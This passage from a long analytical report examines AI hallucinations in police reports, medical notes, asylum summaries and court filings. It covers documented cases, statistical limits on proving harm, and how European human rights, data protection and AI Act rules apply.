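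Draft One also wrote the police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, according to an account by the television station FOX 13 quoted in SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). The Heber City police department was testing Draft One alongside a rival, Code Four. Sergeant Rick Keel told the station that the incident was "when we learned the importance of correcting these AI-generated reports". The department kept using AI and added more review.

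A list of incidents can reveal little about harm. The OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah*, an entry in an international database, classifies the error as harm to "human or fundamental rights" but names nobody whose rights were harmed. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation. Counting such entries measures how many errors made the news, whether or not they had victims.

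A more serious error by Draft One came to light in Australia in October 2026. The program wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats against" a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the body-camera footage heard her say there had been "no threats or anything like that". *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) explains that the police were testing the program on a past case, so the false claim did not affect a live investigation.

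The threat would look normal in a police report, unlike the frog. It could persuade a prosecutor to bring a more serious charge or a judge to keep someone in jail. Fradella and White, who study criminal justice, point out that nearly all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the main basis for resolving a case. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up a trial, where a lawyer could have questioned the officer about the recording.

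Police officers have an advantage over the caseworker who reads an asylum summary, because they were at the scene. An officer who remembers that the woman denied any threats can correct the draft without replaying the footage. This works best soon after the event. An officer who writes up several similar calls at the end of a shift may be no more able to catch an error than a doctor trying to remember whether a patient mentioned smoking.

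Police departments in Colorado told the newspaper Westword that they rely on such checks. A spokeswoman for Frederick, the first department to use Draft One, said its officers thoroughly review and edit the drafts. A spokesman for Aurora said that an officer cannot submit a draft directly to the records system and typically pastes it into another document first. This gives the officer a chance to read the draft but does not show that they read it. In Warren, Michigan, officers testing the program had to write as little as 10% of some narratives, according to Fradella and White.

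Axon designed Draft One not to keep the original text, which makes it very difficult to find out how well officers check its drafts. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another Axon representative compared the draft to earlier versions of a report that an officer types in a word processor, which police do not have to save.

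An officer's own early drafts are a weak comparison for Draft One's, because a company's software writes the first version of a Draft One report. That version is the only direct record of what the software wrote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) gives the example of a report stating that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Without the draft, nobody can tell whether the officer saw the gesture or the model inferred it from the audio.

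The body-camera recording, if the police keep it, can prove that a sentence in the report is false. A defence lawyer could have played the Australian woman's words and shown that the report reversed them. But the recording cannot show whether the software or the officer introduced the error. This allows a dishonest officer to blame the software, and it may make an officer who simply missed a hallucination look like a liar. Running the program again on the same audio would not identify the source of the error, because a language model can produce a different text each time.

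Police departments struggle to identify which reports involved AI. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, requires a disclosure at the bottom of AI-assisted reports. The office searched for that disclosure and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list of their AI-assisted reports. Axon's logs record that an officer generated a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. Axon tracks which reports involve Draft One, and it exported that information for the police in Frederick after a journalist requested the reports.

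EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, and the documents do not prove its inference that Axon set out to avoid accountability. A company can have ordinary commercial reasons to store less data. But the practical finding holds whatever Axon's motives, because the company openly confirmed that it does not keep the drafts. The investigation dates from July 2025, when California was considering a bill to make police keep first drafts. The bill has since become law.

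The prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, announced in September 2024 that it would not accept police reports written with AI. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes it as the first American prosecutor's office to do so publicly, and argues that nobody can assess how well such tools work without published test results. Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, emailed police agencies in November 2026 about disclosing AI in their written narratives.

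EFF does not identify anyone convicted because of a false sentence generated by Draft One, but this is weak evidence that it has never happened. To prove it, a defendant would need to know that the police had used the program, obtain the recording, find the false sentence and show that the software wrote it. Because the draft is missing, the last step is almost impossible unless the officer remembers or admits what happened.

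### False entries in patients' records

In the pilots, doctors often found errors in draft medical notes, including false diagnoses and invented allergies. Well-documented cases in which staff missed a false statement and it affected a patient are much rarer.

In London, a man who did not have diabetes was invited to a diabetes screening, *Fortune* reported in July 2025. His general practice used an AI tool called Annie, made by Anima Health, to process medical documents. Although he had had tonsillitis, the tool's summary of his hospital visit listed diabetes, suspected heart disease and a set of medicines. It also gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City".

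A doctor speaking for the health service told *Fortune* that this was a one-off human error. A member of staff had noticed the mistake and begun to correct the summary, but was distracted and saved the original version, so the hallucination entered the record despite human review.

The cause of the invitation is unusually clear, because a man without diabetes had no other reason to receive one. It resulted from two mistakes, the software's false summary and the employee's slip in saving it. Either alone would have been harmless, so blaming only the software or only the employee is misleading. It is less clear where the false text came from. The address sounds like a placeholder in a sample document, so the tool may have reproduced an example instead of inventing a patient's history. The same uncertainty exists in Adé's case.

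The man apparently suffered no physical injury. A false diabetes diagnosis could do more damage if another doctor relied on it to prescribe a drug that lowers blood sugar, or if an insurer used it to set a premium.

A better-known case did involve serious illness, and it began with a man's own use of ChatGPT rather than a patient's record. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide, which is toxic in large amounts, in place of table salt. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate in the medical sense, and spent three weeks in hospital.

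The doctors established that bromide had poisoned the man, but they did not know what ChatGPT had told him because they did not have his conversation. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that the context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true statement about chemistry and applied it to food. The case is good evidence that a chatbot's advice can contribute to an injury, but not that a hallucination caused this one.

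Few documented injuries do not mean that the risk is negligible. A false sentence harms a patient's body only after several other things have gone wrong. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain an error that could cause serious harm, which is close to the Californian doctors' estimate. Suppose also that doctors correct 80% of these, that somebody later acts on one in ten of the errors that remain, and that one in ten of those actions injures the patient. The last three figures are invented. The number of injuries per note is then

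0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. A pilot with 7,500 notes would expect 0.75 injuries and would have almost an even chance of seeing none. A health system with 2.5 million consultations would expect 250, spread across many clinics and mixed with all the other reasons why patients get worse.

If a study follows *n* independent cases and finds no injuries, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit for the true injury rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 7,500 consultations, that is one in 2,500, or up to 1,000 injuries in 2.5 million consultations. This calculation assumes that the researchers would have noticed every injury. Most pilots of AI scribes measure time, satisfaction and errors in notes, so they could easily miss a patient who became ill months later in another hospital.

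### What a case report can prove

A single well-documented case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The London case shows that an error can end up in the record even when a member of staff notices it. Cases can also show how an error got through, which an average error rate does not. In Birmingham, for example, the force bypassed its own intelligence checks. A near miss, such as the Australian test, can reveal the same kind of failure before anyone is hurt.

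These cases, like the register of court decisions, cannot show how often errors happen. The known incidents are also unusual because their errors were easy to spot. Anyone can look up a football match, Adé knew what her own job was, and no reader would believe the claim about the frog. A wrong date in an asylum interview or a reversed sentence in a police report attracts much less attention. Public incidents therefore probably overrepresent errors that are absurd or easy to check, and people who have a lawyer or a journalist to help them.

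Proving that a hallucination caused a decision requires showing what would have happened without it. The order of events can rule out some explanations, such as that the invented match caused the first decision to ban the fans. The written reasons for a decision also help, especially when they contain the false statement. A more direct test is to remove the false statement and have someone who does not know the earlier result decide again. An immigration department can do this with an application, but a city cannot do it with a famous decision about a football match, because the people deciding again would already have heard of it.

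Sometimes researchers could estimate the effect across many files even though they could not prove it in any one of them. Imagine 100 applications whose summaries each contain a false statement. Officers refuse 60. When other officers of similar ability decide the same applications with correct summaries, they refuse 40. If a false statement never helps an applicant, the share of the refusals that happened because of the errors is

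(60 − 40) ÷ 60 = 1/3

So the errors changed the result for 20 of the 60 applicants, but these figures don't show which 20. Each applicant can show only a one-in-three chance that the error mattered. If applicants had to prove that the error probably changed their result, and had no other evidence, all 60 would fail, including the 20 who would have been accepted without the error.

Evidence from the individual file can improve on that average. The error probably changed the outcome if the false statement is the only reason given for refusal, but probably not if the officer's notes record a separate and sufficient reason. Keeping the original document, the model's output and the officer's changes makes it possible to separate the 20 cases in which the error made a difference from the other 40. If the office deletes the draft, the estimate for every case remains one in three.

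## Which rights are harmed, and how

A person who cannot prove that a hallucination changed a decision may still have a valid human rights complaint. Human rights law protects people from certain outcomes, such as detention without good grounds, and from unfair procedures, such as a trial in which the defendant cannot challenge the evidence.

### Which rights the literature discusses

Nobody has counted how often hallucinations breach each right. The rights below are not ranked, and most appear repeatedly in recent work on AI in public decisions. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) from CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, cover the rights to a fair trial, liberty, private life and an effective remedy, and freedom from discrimination. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025), the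 United Nations expert on the independence of judges and lawyers, concentrates on access to justice, equality before the law and a fair trial. UNESCO's draft guidelines for courts, as quoted by Fortune (2024), name fair trial, effective remedy, privacy and data protection.

For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) asked developers, users and experts which rights their systems might affect, in 38 interviews across five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. Developers and users mostly mentioned privacy and data protection, and sometimes discrimination and access to a remedy. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Two respondents from companies that build asylum tools saw no risk to the right to asylum. How often people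 mention a right therefore measures their awareness of it, not how much danger it is in.

These lists contain little about health. CEPEJ, Satterthwaite and UNESCO wrote about courts, and FRA studied asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits. This section includes the rights to life and health because AI scribes make errors that can affect treatment.

Academic taxonomies usually classify harms rather than rights. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) reviews 200 studies and classifies unreliable output separately from high-stakes decisions. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists defamation and legal inaccuracies among the kinds of hallucination.

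The table shows where three main treaties protect each right. The EU Charter binds EU countries only when they apply EU law.

| Right | European Convention on Human Rights | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | EU Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair trial, presumption of innocence | Article 6 | Article 14 | Articles 47, 48 |
| Liberty | Article 5 | Article 9 | Article 6 |
| Life, health, bodily integrity | Articles 2, 8 | Articles 6, 7 | Articles 2, 3, 35 |
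| Protection from return to persecution | Article 3 | Article 7 | Articles 18, 19 |
| Private life, reputation | Article 8 | Article 17 | Articles 7, 8 |
| Equality | Article 14 | Article 26 | Articles 20, 21 |
| Reasons, effective remedy | Articles 6, 13 | Articles 2(3), 14 | Articles 41, 47 |

### Harm, risk and procedural wrong

When people say that a hallucination "harmed someone's rights", they may mean that the person has lost something, such as a week of freedom. They may mean only that the person faces a risk, because their file contains a false statement that somebody could act on. Or they may mean that an official broke a rule about how to reach a decision, which is a procedural wrong even if following the rule would have led to the same result.

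The asylum example contains all three. When the summary wrongly puts the man at home during the raid, he faces a risk. When the caseworker refuses him because of a contradiction he never made, he suffers a procedural wrong, even if his claim would have failed for another reason. If the state then returns him to the soldiers and they torture him, the risk has become actual harm.

FRA defines a risk to a fundamental right as any potential interference with it, and stresses that only courts can decide whether a violation has occurred. This broad definition suits an office deciding whether to buy a tool, because the office can act before anyone gets hurt. It works less well for describing past events, since it would cover both a false statement that a caseworker deleted at once and a wrongful deportation.

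Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel's *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (2025), which the law firm wrote for a group of scholars, explains that a California prosecutor who misstates the law commits misconduct even without bad faith. But to overturn a conviction under state law, the defendant must show a reasonable probability of a better result without the misconduct. A court can therefore find that a prosecutor committed misconduct by citing an invented case and still let the conviction stand.

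### Fair trial and the presumption of innocence

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. This includes equality of arms, which means each side must have a reasonable chance to present its case and answer the other side's. The European Court assesses whether the proceedings were fair as a whole, so a fictitious citation that the opponent exposes before the hearing will rarely make a trial unfair.

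A breach is more likely if the false statement is important to the result and the defendant has no real chance to challenge it. In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye*, a Turkish court had convicted a teacher largely because he had allegedly used the messaging app ByLock. Euronews (2023) reports that the European Court found the conviction "based decisively" on this and ruled that Türkiye had violated Article 6. One problem was that the defence had no proper opportunity to test the electronic data. The case did not involve a language model, but the principle would help a defendant whose conviction depended on an AI transcript of a recording the police had deleted.

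The presumption of innocence requires the prosecution to prove guilt and gives the accused the benefit of any doubt. A false sentence in a police report does not automatically breach this presumption, but the defendant may end up having to disprove the sentence. Suppose a report states that a man made a threatening gesture, the officer no longer remembers the incident, and there is no video. If the judge accepts the report because the man cannot prove that he kept his hands still, he has had to prove his innocence.

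CEPEJ warns that "hallucinations of law" threaten legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law is and foresee how courts will apply it. People cannot foresee a ruling based on a precedent that an AI invented. If a court used such a precedent to extend a criminal offence, it could also breach Article 7, which forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when it was committed.

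In *Maaouia v. France* (2000), the European Court held that Article 6 does not apply to decisions about whether foreigners may enter or stay in a country. The man in the asylum example must therefore rely on other rights, although his case may be as serious as a criminal trial.

### Liberty

Under Article 5, police need reasonable suspicion to arrest a person for an offence. In *Fox, Campbell and Hartley v. United Kingdom* (1990), the European Court defined this as facts or information that would satisfy an objective observer that the person may have committed the offence. A hallucination can make it seem that police have such facts when they do not. The invented threats against a woman's life in the Australian test of Draft One could have had this effect.

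A court can test how much the false statement mattered by removing it and considering whether the remaining facts justify the arrest. If they do, the arrest may still be lawful. If they don't, its lawfulness depends partly on what the police could reasonably have known at the time, because an arrest is not always unlawful when police honestly relied on information that later proves false. An officer who had the recording and did not play it would have a weaker defence than one who acted on an urgent call.

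Judges who keep someone in jail before trial must also give proper reasons. The European Court of Human Rights has held that "vague and general references" to the evidence in a file are not enough to show reasonable suspicion. In *Demirtaş v. Türkiye (No. 4)*, the Court found several violations of Article 5, including inadequate reasons for more than four years of detention and a lack of access to the investigation file.

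AI drafting could make inadequate reasons harder to recognise. A judge without specific evidence might once have written a standard formula, which an appeal court could easily identify. A language model can turn the same formula into a detailed paragraph with dates and witnesses. The appeal court then has to compare each detail with the file, and the detained person needs access to the file to point out the errors. CEPEJ recommends that a person fully review every AI-assisted decision that could deprive someone of liberty.

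### Life, health and bodily integrity

Article 2 requires states to protect life, including the lives of hospital patients. In *Lopes de Sousa Fernandes v. Portugal* (2017), the European Court held that a death caused by a doctor's negligence is normally not a violation by the state if the state has adequate rules to protect patients and enforces them. The state can be responsible in exceptional cases, for example when the authorities knew or should have known about a systemic failure and did not fix it.

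Suppose an AI scribe omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and another doctor gives the patient penicillin. If the patient dies, her family may have a strong negligence claim but a weak claim under Article 2. The Article 2 claim would be stronger if the health ministry had test results showing that the scribe often got drugs and allergies wrong, and had let hospitals keep using it without extra checks. An audit like Ontario's would be useful evidence of what the authorities knew.

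Article 8 protects bodily integrity as part of private life, including the right to make informed decisions about one's own treatment. If a patient agrees to an unnecessary biopsy because her notes contain an invented finding, her consent is based on false information, and she has a complaint even if the biopsy causes no complications. The opposite error, such as an invented "no masses found", can harm a patient by delaying a test she needs.

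For now, the evidence on health mostly concerns risk, since researchers have documented few injuries.

### Protection from return to persecution

The Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to places where their life or freedom is in danger, a rule known as non-refoulement. The European Court bases a similar rule on Article 3, the ban on torture and inhuman treatment. Under *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the test is whether there are substantial grounds for believing that the person faces a real risk of such treatment.

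Applicants often have little evidence beyond their own account. In *J.K. and Others v. Sweden* (2016), the European Court said that authorities must frequently give them the benefit of the doubt, but that an applicant must explain apparent inaccuracies when there are strong reasons to question the account. The man in the example therefore loses the benefit of the doubt and has to explain a contradiction that the AI hallucinated in the summary. If he doesn't know about the summary, his failure to explain may look like further evidence that he is lying.

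An expert interviewed by FRA described a similar danger with software that identifies dialects. If the software fails to recognise an asylum applicant's dialect, officials will presume that the applicant is lying about where they come from. The company that developed one such tool initially saw no risk to the right to asylum, but later acknowledged that the tool's results might influence the decision.

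An error about conditions in a country can affect many more people than an error about one interview. If a policy search tool wrongly reports that the police in a region protect women from domestic violence, caseworkers may repeat the mistake in every claim from that region.

A refused applicant who can still appeal has not yet been returned but is at risk of it. Because the harm may be irreversible, the European Court requires a close examination of such claims and a remedy that stops the removal during the examination. A right to appeal from abroad would not help someone already in prison there.

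### Private life and reputation

The clearest legal precedent for false text in an official file predates language models. In 2003, Turkish police arrested Cemalettin Canlı, and while his case was pending, the court received a police form that listed him under "Records of Guilt" as a member of two illegal organisations. In 1990, a court had acquitted him of belonging to one of them, and the proceedings about the other had ended without a conviction. Newspapers reported the false information.

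In *Cemalettin Canlı v. Turkey* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the inaccurate report and sending it to the Turkish court interfered with Canlı's private life, which includes his reputation. It found a violation of Article 8 and awarded him €5,000 for distress. By then, the Turkish court had also acquitted him of the charges from the demonstration, so the false report had violated his rights without leading to a conviction.

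The judges objected to what the form stated and also to its omissions. It did not mention the acquittal or the end of the other proceedings, although police regulations required it to include both. An AI summary that correctly reported a man's arrest but omitted his acquittal could cause the same harm.

The judgment has limits as a precedent for AI. Türkiye lost because its police had broken their own regulations, so the judges did not need to decide whether the interference could otherwise have been justified. A court might also consider a minor error, such as a wrong job title, too trivial to affect private life. But the case makes it difficult for a public body to argue that false text is harmless until it changes a decision. Deleting the text may also come too late, since newspaper readers had already read about Canlı.

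### Reasons and an effective remedy

Article 13 gives anyone with an arguable complaint under the Convention the right to an effective remedy before a national authority. To use that right, people need to know why they lost so they can decide whether and how to appeal. A false reason can be worse than a short one. Someone refused for "insufficient evidence" can look for more evidence, but someone refused because of an invented contradiction may spend the whole appeal defending an account that was consistent from the start.

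People also find it hard to challenge a tool they don't know about. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office does not intend to tell asylum applicants when it uses AI in their cases. Two users of a similar search tool told FRA that applicants did not know about it either. One added that an appeal could therefore argue only that officials had overlooked relevant sources, not contest the use of AI. Another respondent pointed out that applicants don't currently learn how human staff choose their sources.

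The comparison is fair for a search tool, but less so for a summary. An applicant can find a missing report on his country without knowing how the office searched for it, but he can't correct a false summary of his interview unless he sees it. CEPEJ's guidelines for courts say that the parties have a right to know which parts of a decision AI helped to produce. A general notice that "AI may have assisted" would meet only a small part of this need. Giving the applicant the transcript and the summary would be more useful.

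Automation bias can also distort the reasons judges give. Satterthwaite describes UNESCO's concern that judges may begin to explain why they departed from a system's suggestion instead of why they reached their decision. If the suggestion contains a hallucination, the judge then has to argue against a false starting point. CEPEJ recommends that judges never have to justify rejecting an AI suggestion.

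### Whether a corrected error harms any right

Public bodies sometimes argue that a hallucination harms nobody's rights if someone catches and corrects it. This is true of many errors. If a caseworker deletes a false sentence before anyone relies on it, the applicant loses nothing. A higher court can also cure some unfairness by rehearing the case properly.

The argument fails when the correction takes time that the person cannot get back. Kyle Kjoller, the Californian mentioned earlier, was a 57-year-old welder facing gun charges. A judge ordered him held without bail in April 2025, according to *Prosecutor Used Flawed A.I. to Keep a Man in Jail* (2025). He challenged the order in August. His lawyers said that three of the eight cases cited in the prosecutors' response did not exist and that three more did not support the point made. The prosecutors first denied that AI was responsible.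 In February 2026 they admitted that the errors had "all the markings" of AI hallucinations, according to *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, a page by Civil Rights Corps, which represents him.

The ABA Journal reports that the appeal court ordered a new bail hearing and that Kjoller's trial ended in a conviction for illegal possession of firearms. The conviction does not show that his detention before trial was justified, because a guilty person may still have been entitled to bail. The false citations could not have caused his jailing in April, since prosecutors filed them months later. They may have delayed his challenge to the detention, but the published facts do not show whether they did, or for how long.

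One of his lawyers also asked for $23,000 for the time spent finding the errors, more than seven times the median sum that American courts have ordered lawyers to pay in the register's cases. The appeal court twice refused to impose sanctions but later reopened the question. In August 2026 it said it intended to appoint a referee to establish the facts. A year after the challenge began, the parties were still arguing about how the citations got into the brief.

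Delay can breach a right. Article 6 requires a hearing within a reasonable time, and Article 5 entitles detained people to a speedy decision on whether their detention is lawful. Satterthwaite notes that about a third of the world's prisoners are awaiting trial, so even short delays can deprive people of a great deal of freedom. Spending a few days tracing fictitious cases will not normally make proceedings unreasonably long, but it adds to any other delays.

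A serious loss does not always violate a right. The European Court held in *Benham v. United Kingdom* (1996) that detention under a court order does not become unlawful just because a higher court later finds that the judge made a mistake. A person could therefore spend two weeks in jail because of a hallucinated precedent, win the appeal, and still have no claim under Article 5. This would be a gap in legal protection, because the person would still have been harmed.

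### When unequal error rates become discrimination

A tool can treat every user identically and still disadvantage some groups, which lawyers call indirect discrimination. In *D.H. and Others v. Czech Republic* (2007), which concerned Roma children placed in special schools, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that reliable statistics can establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. The state then had to justify the difference, and the claimants did not have to prove intent to discriminate.

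In a hypothetical example, an office uses AI to summarise 10,000 asylum interviews, 2,000 of them in a language the software handles poorly. Caseworkers miss half of the serious errors, and one in four of those missed leads to a wrong refusal.

| | Other languages | Poorly supported language |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Summaries with a serious error | 160 (2%) | 120 (6%) |
| Errors that caseworkers miss | 80 | 60 |
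| Wrong refusals | 20 | 15 |

Speakers of the poorly supported language make up 20% of the applicants but receive 43% of the wrong refusals. The office could truthfully report an average error rate of 2.8% without noticing this difference.

A claimant would have to prove that the errors fall more heavily on a group that the law protects. Article 14 names language and national origin but not accent, so someone with a strong accent would probably argue that it is closely tied to where they come from. The European Court also treats disability as a protected status. The claimant would also have to prove that the errors put the group at a real disadvantage. Draft summaries might contain more errors for one group, but the difference might disappear if caseworkers corrected them all. Article 14 applies only to matters connected with another Convention right, such as private life, while Article 26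 of the International Covenant has no such restriction.

General research on AI errors can support a claim but will rarely be enough to prove it. Satterthwaite reports that AI translation is significantly less reliable for languages with little online text, including many Indigenous languages. The Whisper study found more hallucinations in clips from speakers with aphasia, but it tested software from 2023 on research interviews. A person with aphasia who complains about a court transcript in 2026 would need evidence of how the version the court used performs on similar recordings.

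Small audits will often miss a difference even when it is large. If the office in the example checked 100 summaries from each group, it would expect to find two errors in one and six in the other, a gap that could easily arise by chance. If it checked 1,000 from each group, it would expect 20 and 60, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. The Home Office's check of live summaries covered only 203. The Open Rights Group notes that nobody outside the department knows how the errors in the earlier pilot varied by nationality or language. Claimants face a serious obstacle because the office they are suing holds the evidence they need.

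If a claimant establishes the disadvantage, the state can try to justify it by showing, for example, that the tool saves time for everyone or that human summaries were even less accurate for the same group. The claimant could reply that the office should use human summaries for the affected language. If the tool saves 23 minutes per case, as in the Home Office pilot, excluding 2,000 cases would take about 770 more hours of staff time, but the office would keep four-fifths of the savings. With that alternative available, the state would find it hard to justify using the tool for everyone.

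Disabled people may have a simpler argument, because the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities counts the denial of reasonable accommodation as discrimination. A witness with aphasia could ask for a human transcriber without proving how often the software fails for other people with aphasia. She would need to show that she needed the adjustment and that it would not place a disproportionate burden on the court.

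### Harm to trust in institutions

Hallucinations can also damage confidence in courts, police and hospitals. Emery Celli Brinckerhoff Abady Ward & Maazel warns in its letter that false citations could lead to "an erosion of public trust in the judicial system". This is plausible, but the letter cites no measurement of any loss of trust. The OECD's *Generative AI Hallucinations Undermine Legal Proceedings*, an AI-written entry in an incident database, classifies invented citations as harm to both fundamental rights and the public interest, without separating the two.

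Harm to individuals and loss of public confidence need separating because either can occur without the other. The invented football match embarrassed West Midlands Police whether or not it affected any supporter's chance of getting a ticket. An undetected error in an asylum applicant's summary may severely harm the applicant without affecting public confidence.

The law also treats harm to individuals differently from damage to institutions. Only a victim of the alleged violation can complain to the European Court, so someone who has merely lost faith in the courts cannot. Parliaments, inspectors and professional regulators usually have to deal with damage to an institution, and they can act without identifying an individual victim.

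Public trust is a poor measure of how well an institution protects rights, because a court that hides its mistakes may keep the public's confidence while more people lose cases unfairly. Publishing those mistakes may reduce confidence but make the court safer. A court should be judged by whether people have good reason to trust it. In a 2023 survey cited by UNESCO (2024), 44% of judges and other legal professionals had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. UNESCO published its final guidelines for courts in December 2025, with fifteen principles that include transparency and human oversight, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025).

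Damage to an institution can eventually harm people who had no part in the original case. If a judgment contains a fictitious precedent, lawyers may rely on it when advising other clients. A tenant who receives such advice may give up a good claim, and her loss will not appear in any court record.

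## What the law requires and what remedy a person has

Very few laws mention hallucinations, so someone harmed by a false statement in an official file usually has to rely on older rules about accurate records and fair decisions. These rules apply whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The European Union has passed a law on AI, but most of the duties that would help such a person do not apply yet.

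### The right to an accurate record

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, the UK GDPR, cover information about an identifiable person, even if it is false. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them, and Article 16 lets them have errors corrected. Under Article 19, the organisation must normally also report the correction to anyone it gave the data to.

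Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that an exam candidate's answers were his personal data, but that he could not use the right to correction to correct wrong answers, because the script was meant to show what he knew at the time. By the same logic, a summary of an asylum interview should show what the applicant said. The man in the asylum example can have the sentence about the raid corrected by pointing to the transcript, without proving where he was that day.

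The applicant may find it harder to remove the caseworker's conclusion than to correct the false sentence behind it. In *YS* (2014), people seeking Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos on their applications. The Court held that the facts about them in the memos were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. An office could therefore correct the false sentence but leave the credibility finding in place until someone challenged the decision itself.

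Separate rules require the police to distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. This is harder when a program turns an officer's impression into a statement of fact, such as that a suspect "made a threatening gesture". Data protection regulators have no power over courts acting in their judicial role, so a person who finds a hallucination in a judgment normally has to appeal.

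### Whether a signature makes a decision human

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. European regulators have said that purely formal approval by a person does not exempt a decision from this rule, so an officer's signature alone would not exempt a refusal letter written by a language model. Their guidance requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the result and considers all the relevant data.

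Britain has replaced Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They permit more automated decisions, but keep stricter limits for sensitive data such as religion or political opinions, which asylum files often contain. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

These rules still apply when an officer signs a draft without reading it, but they clearly do not apply when the officer reads the whole file and forms an independent view. It is harder to say whether they apply when a caseworker thinks carefully about the claim but reads only the summary, because the caseworker has made a real judgement but based it on facts that a machine selected and got wrong.

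The EU Court's judgment in *SCHUFA* (2023) offers such an applicant some help. A lender had refused a woman credit after a German credit agency calculated her score. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lawyer could compare the score to an interview summary, but the comparison is imperfect because a poor score nearly always led to a refusal, while a caseworker who reads a summary must still apply the law. Article 22 therefore probably does not cover most summaries, and the duty of accuracy is a safer basis for a complaint.

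### Which tools the EU treats as high-risk

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in an annex. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose the provider, usually the developer, intends for the system, and a provider cannot avoid a high-risk classification just by requiring a human to take part.

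A system on the list can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The table combines examples from the guidelines with the European Commission's examples for courts.

| Task | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the reasons for a judgment | High-risk | Applies the law to the facts |
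| Transcribing a court hearing | Not high-risk | Only records what people said |
| Summarising the key arguments from a hearing | Possibly high-risk | May affect the judge's evaluation |
| Transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising an asylum interview | Exempt | Preparatory |
| Finding discrepancies that bear on an applicant's credibility | High-risk | Helps to examine the claim |
| Marking word-for-word differences between two statements | Exempt | Does not judge whether they matter |
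| Correcting the grammar of a finished asylum decision | Exempt | Improves completed work |

The Commission accepts that errors in court transcription may affect fundamental rights but does not think this makes the tool high-risk. The Act's strictest duties could therefore not apply to a transcription system that invents a confession, even though they apply to a system that drafts an undisputed payment order.

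The exemption for asylum summaries is questionable. The Act exempts preparatory tasks because they can have very little effect on the later assessment, but a two-page summary of a 50-page interview can determine which facts a caseworker notices. The Commission's general example of a preparatory tool is one that supplies relevant laws and internal guidance, which qualifies because it does not analyse the individual case. An interview summary deals only with the individual case. The Commission also exempts software that files an applicant's documents, but only if it leaves nothing out, a condition no summary can meet.

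The European Commission adds that a summarising tool loses the exemption if it goes beyond its function, for example by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". This condition could refer to what the provider designed the tool to do. No provider intends its product to hallucinate, so on that reading a tool could keep the exemption however often it invented facts. If the condition refers to what the tool does in practice, a single false sentence might be enough to lose the exemption, and hardly any language model would qualify. The passage gives no acceptable error rate. A workable compromise would be to require providers to show, with published tests on real interviews, that such errors are rare.

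The exemption also depends on how an office combines its tools. The Commission treats several components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. In the asylum example, one system summarised the interview and drafted the reasons for refusal, so it would be high-risk as a whole. If the caseworker had read the summary and typed the reasons by hand, the summarising tool might have been exempt, even though the false sentence would have led to the same refusal.

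For policing, the list covers tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim, work like lie detectors, evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk of offending, or profile people during investigations. It does not include tools that write reports. A program like Draft One would probably not be covered unless it also evaluated evidence, even though a threat it invented in a report could help keep someone in jail.

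In health care, the list includes tools that decide eligibility for public services or prioritise emergency calls. Other clinical software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. An AI scribe that only records consultations and drafts notes may not meet that definition, but one that also suggests diagnoses is more likely to.

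These are draft guidelines, published for consultation in May 2026, and the EU Court will have the final word on what the Act means.

### What high-risk status would give a person

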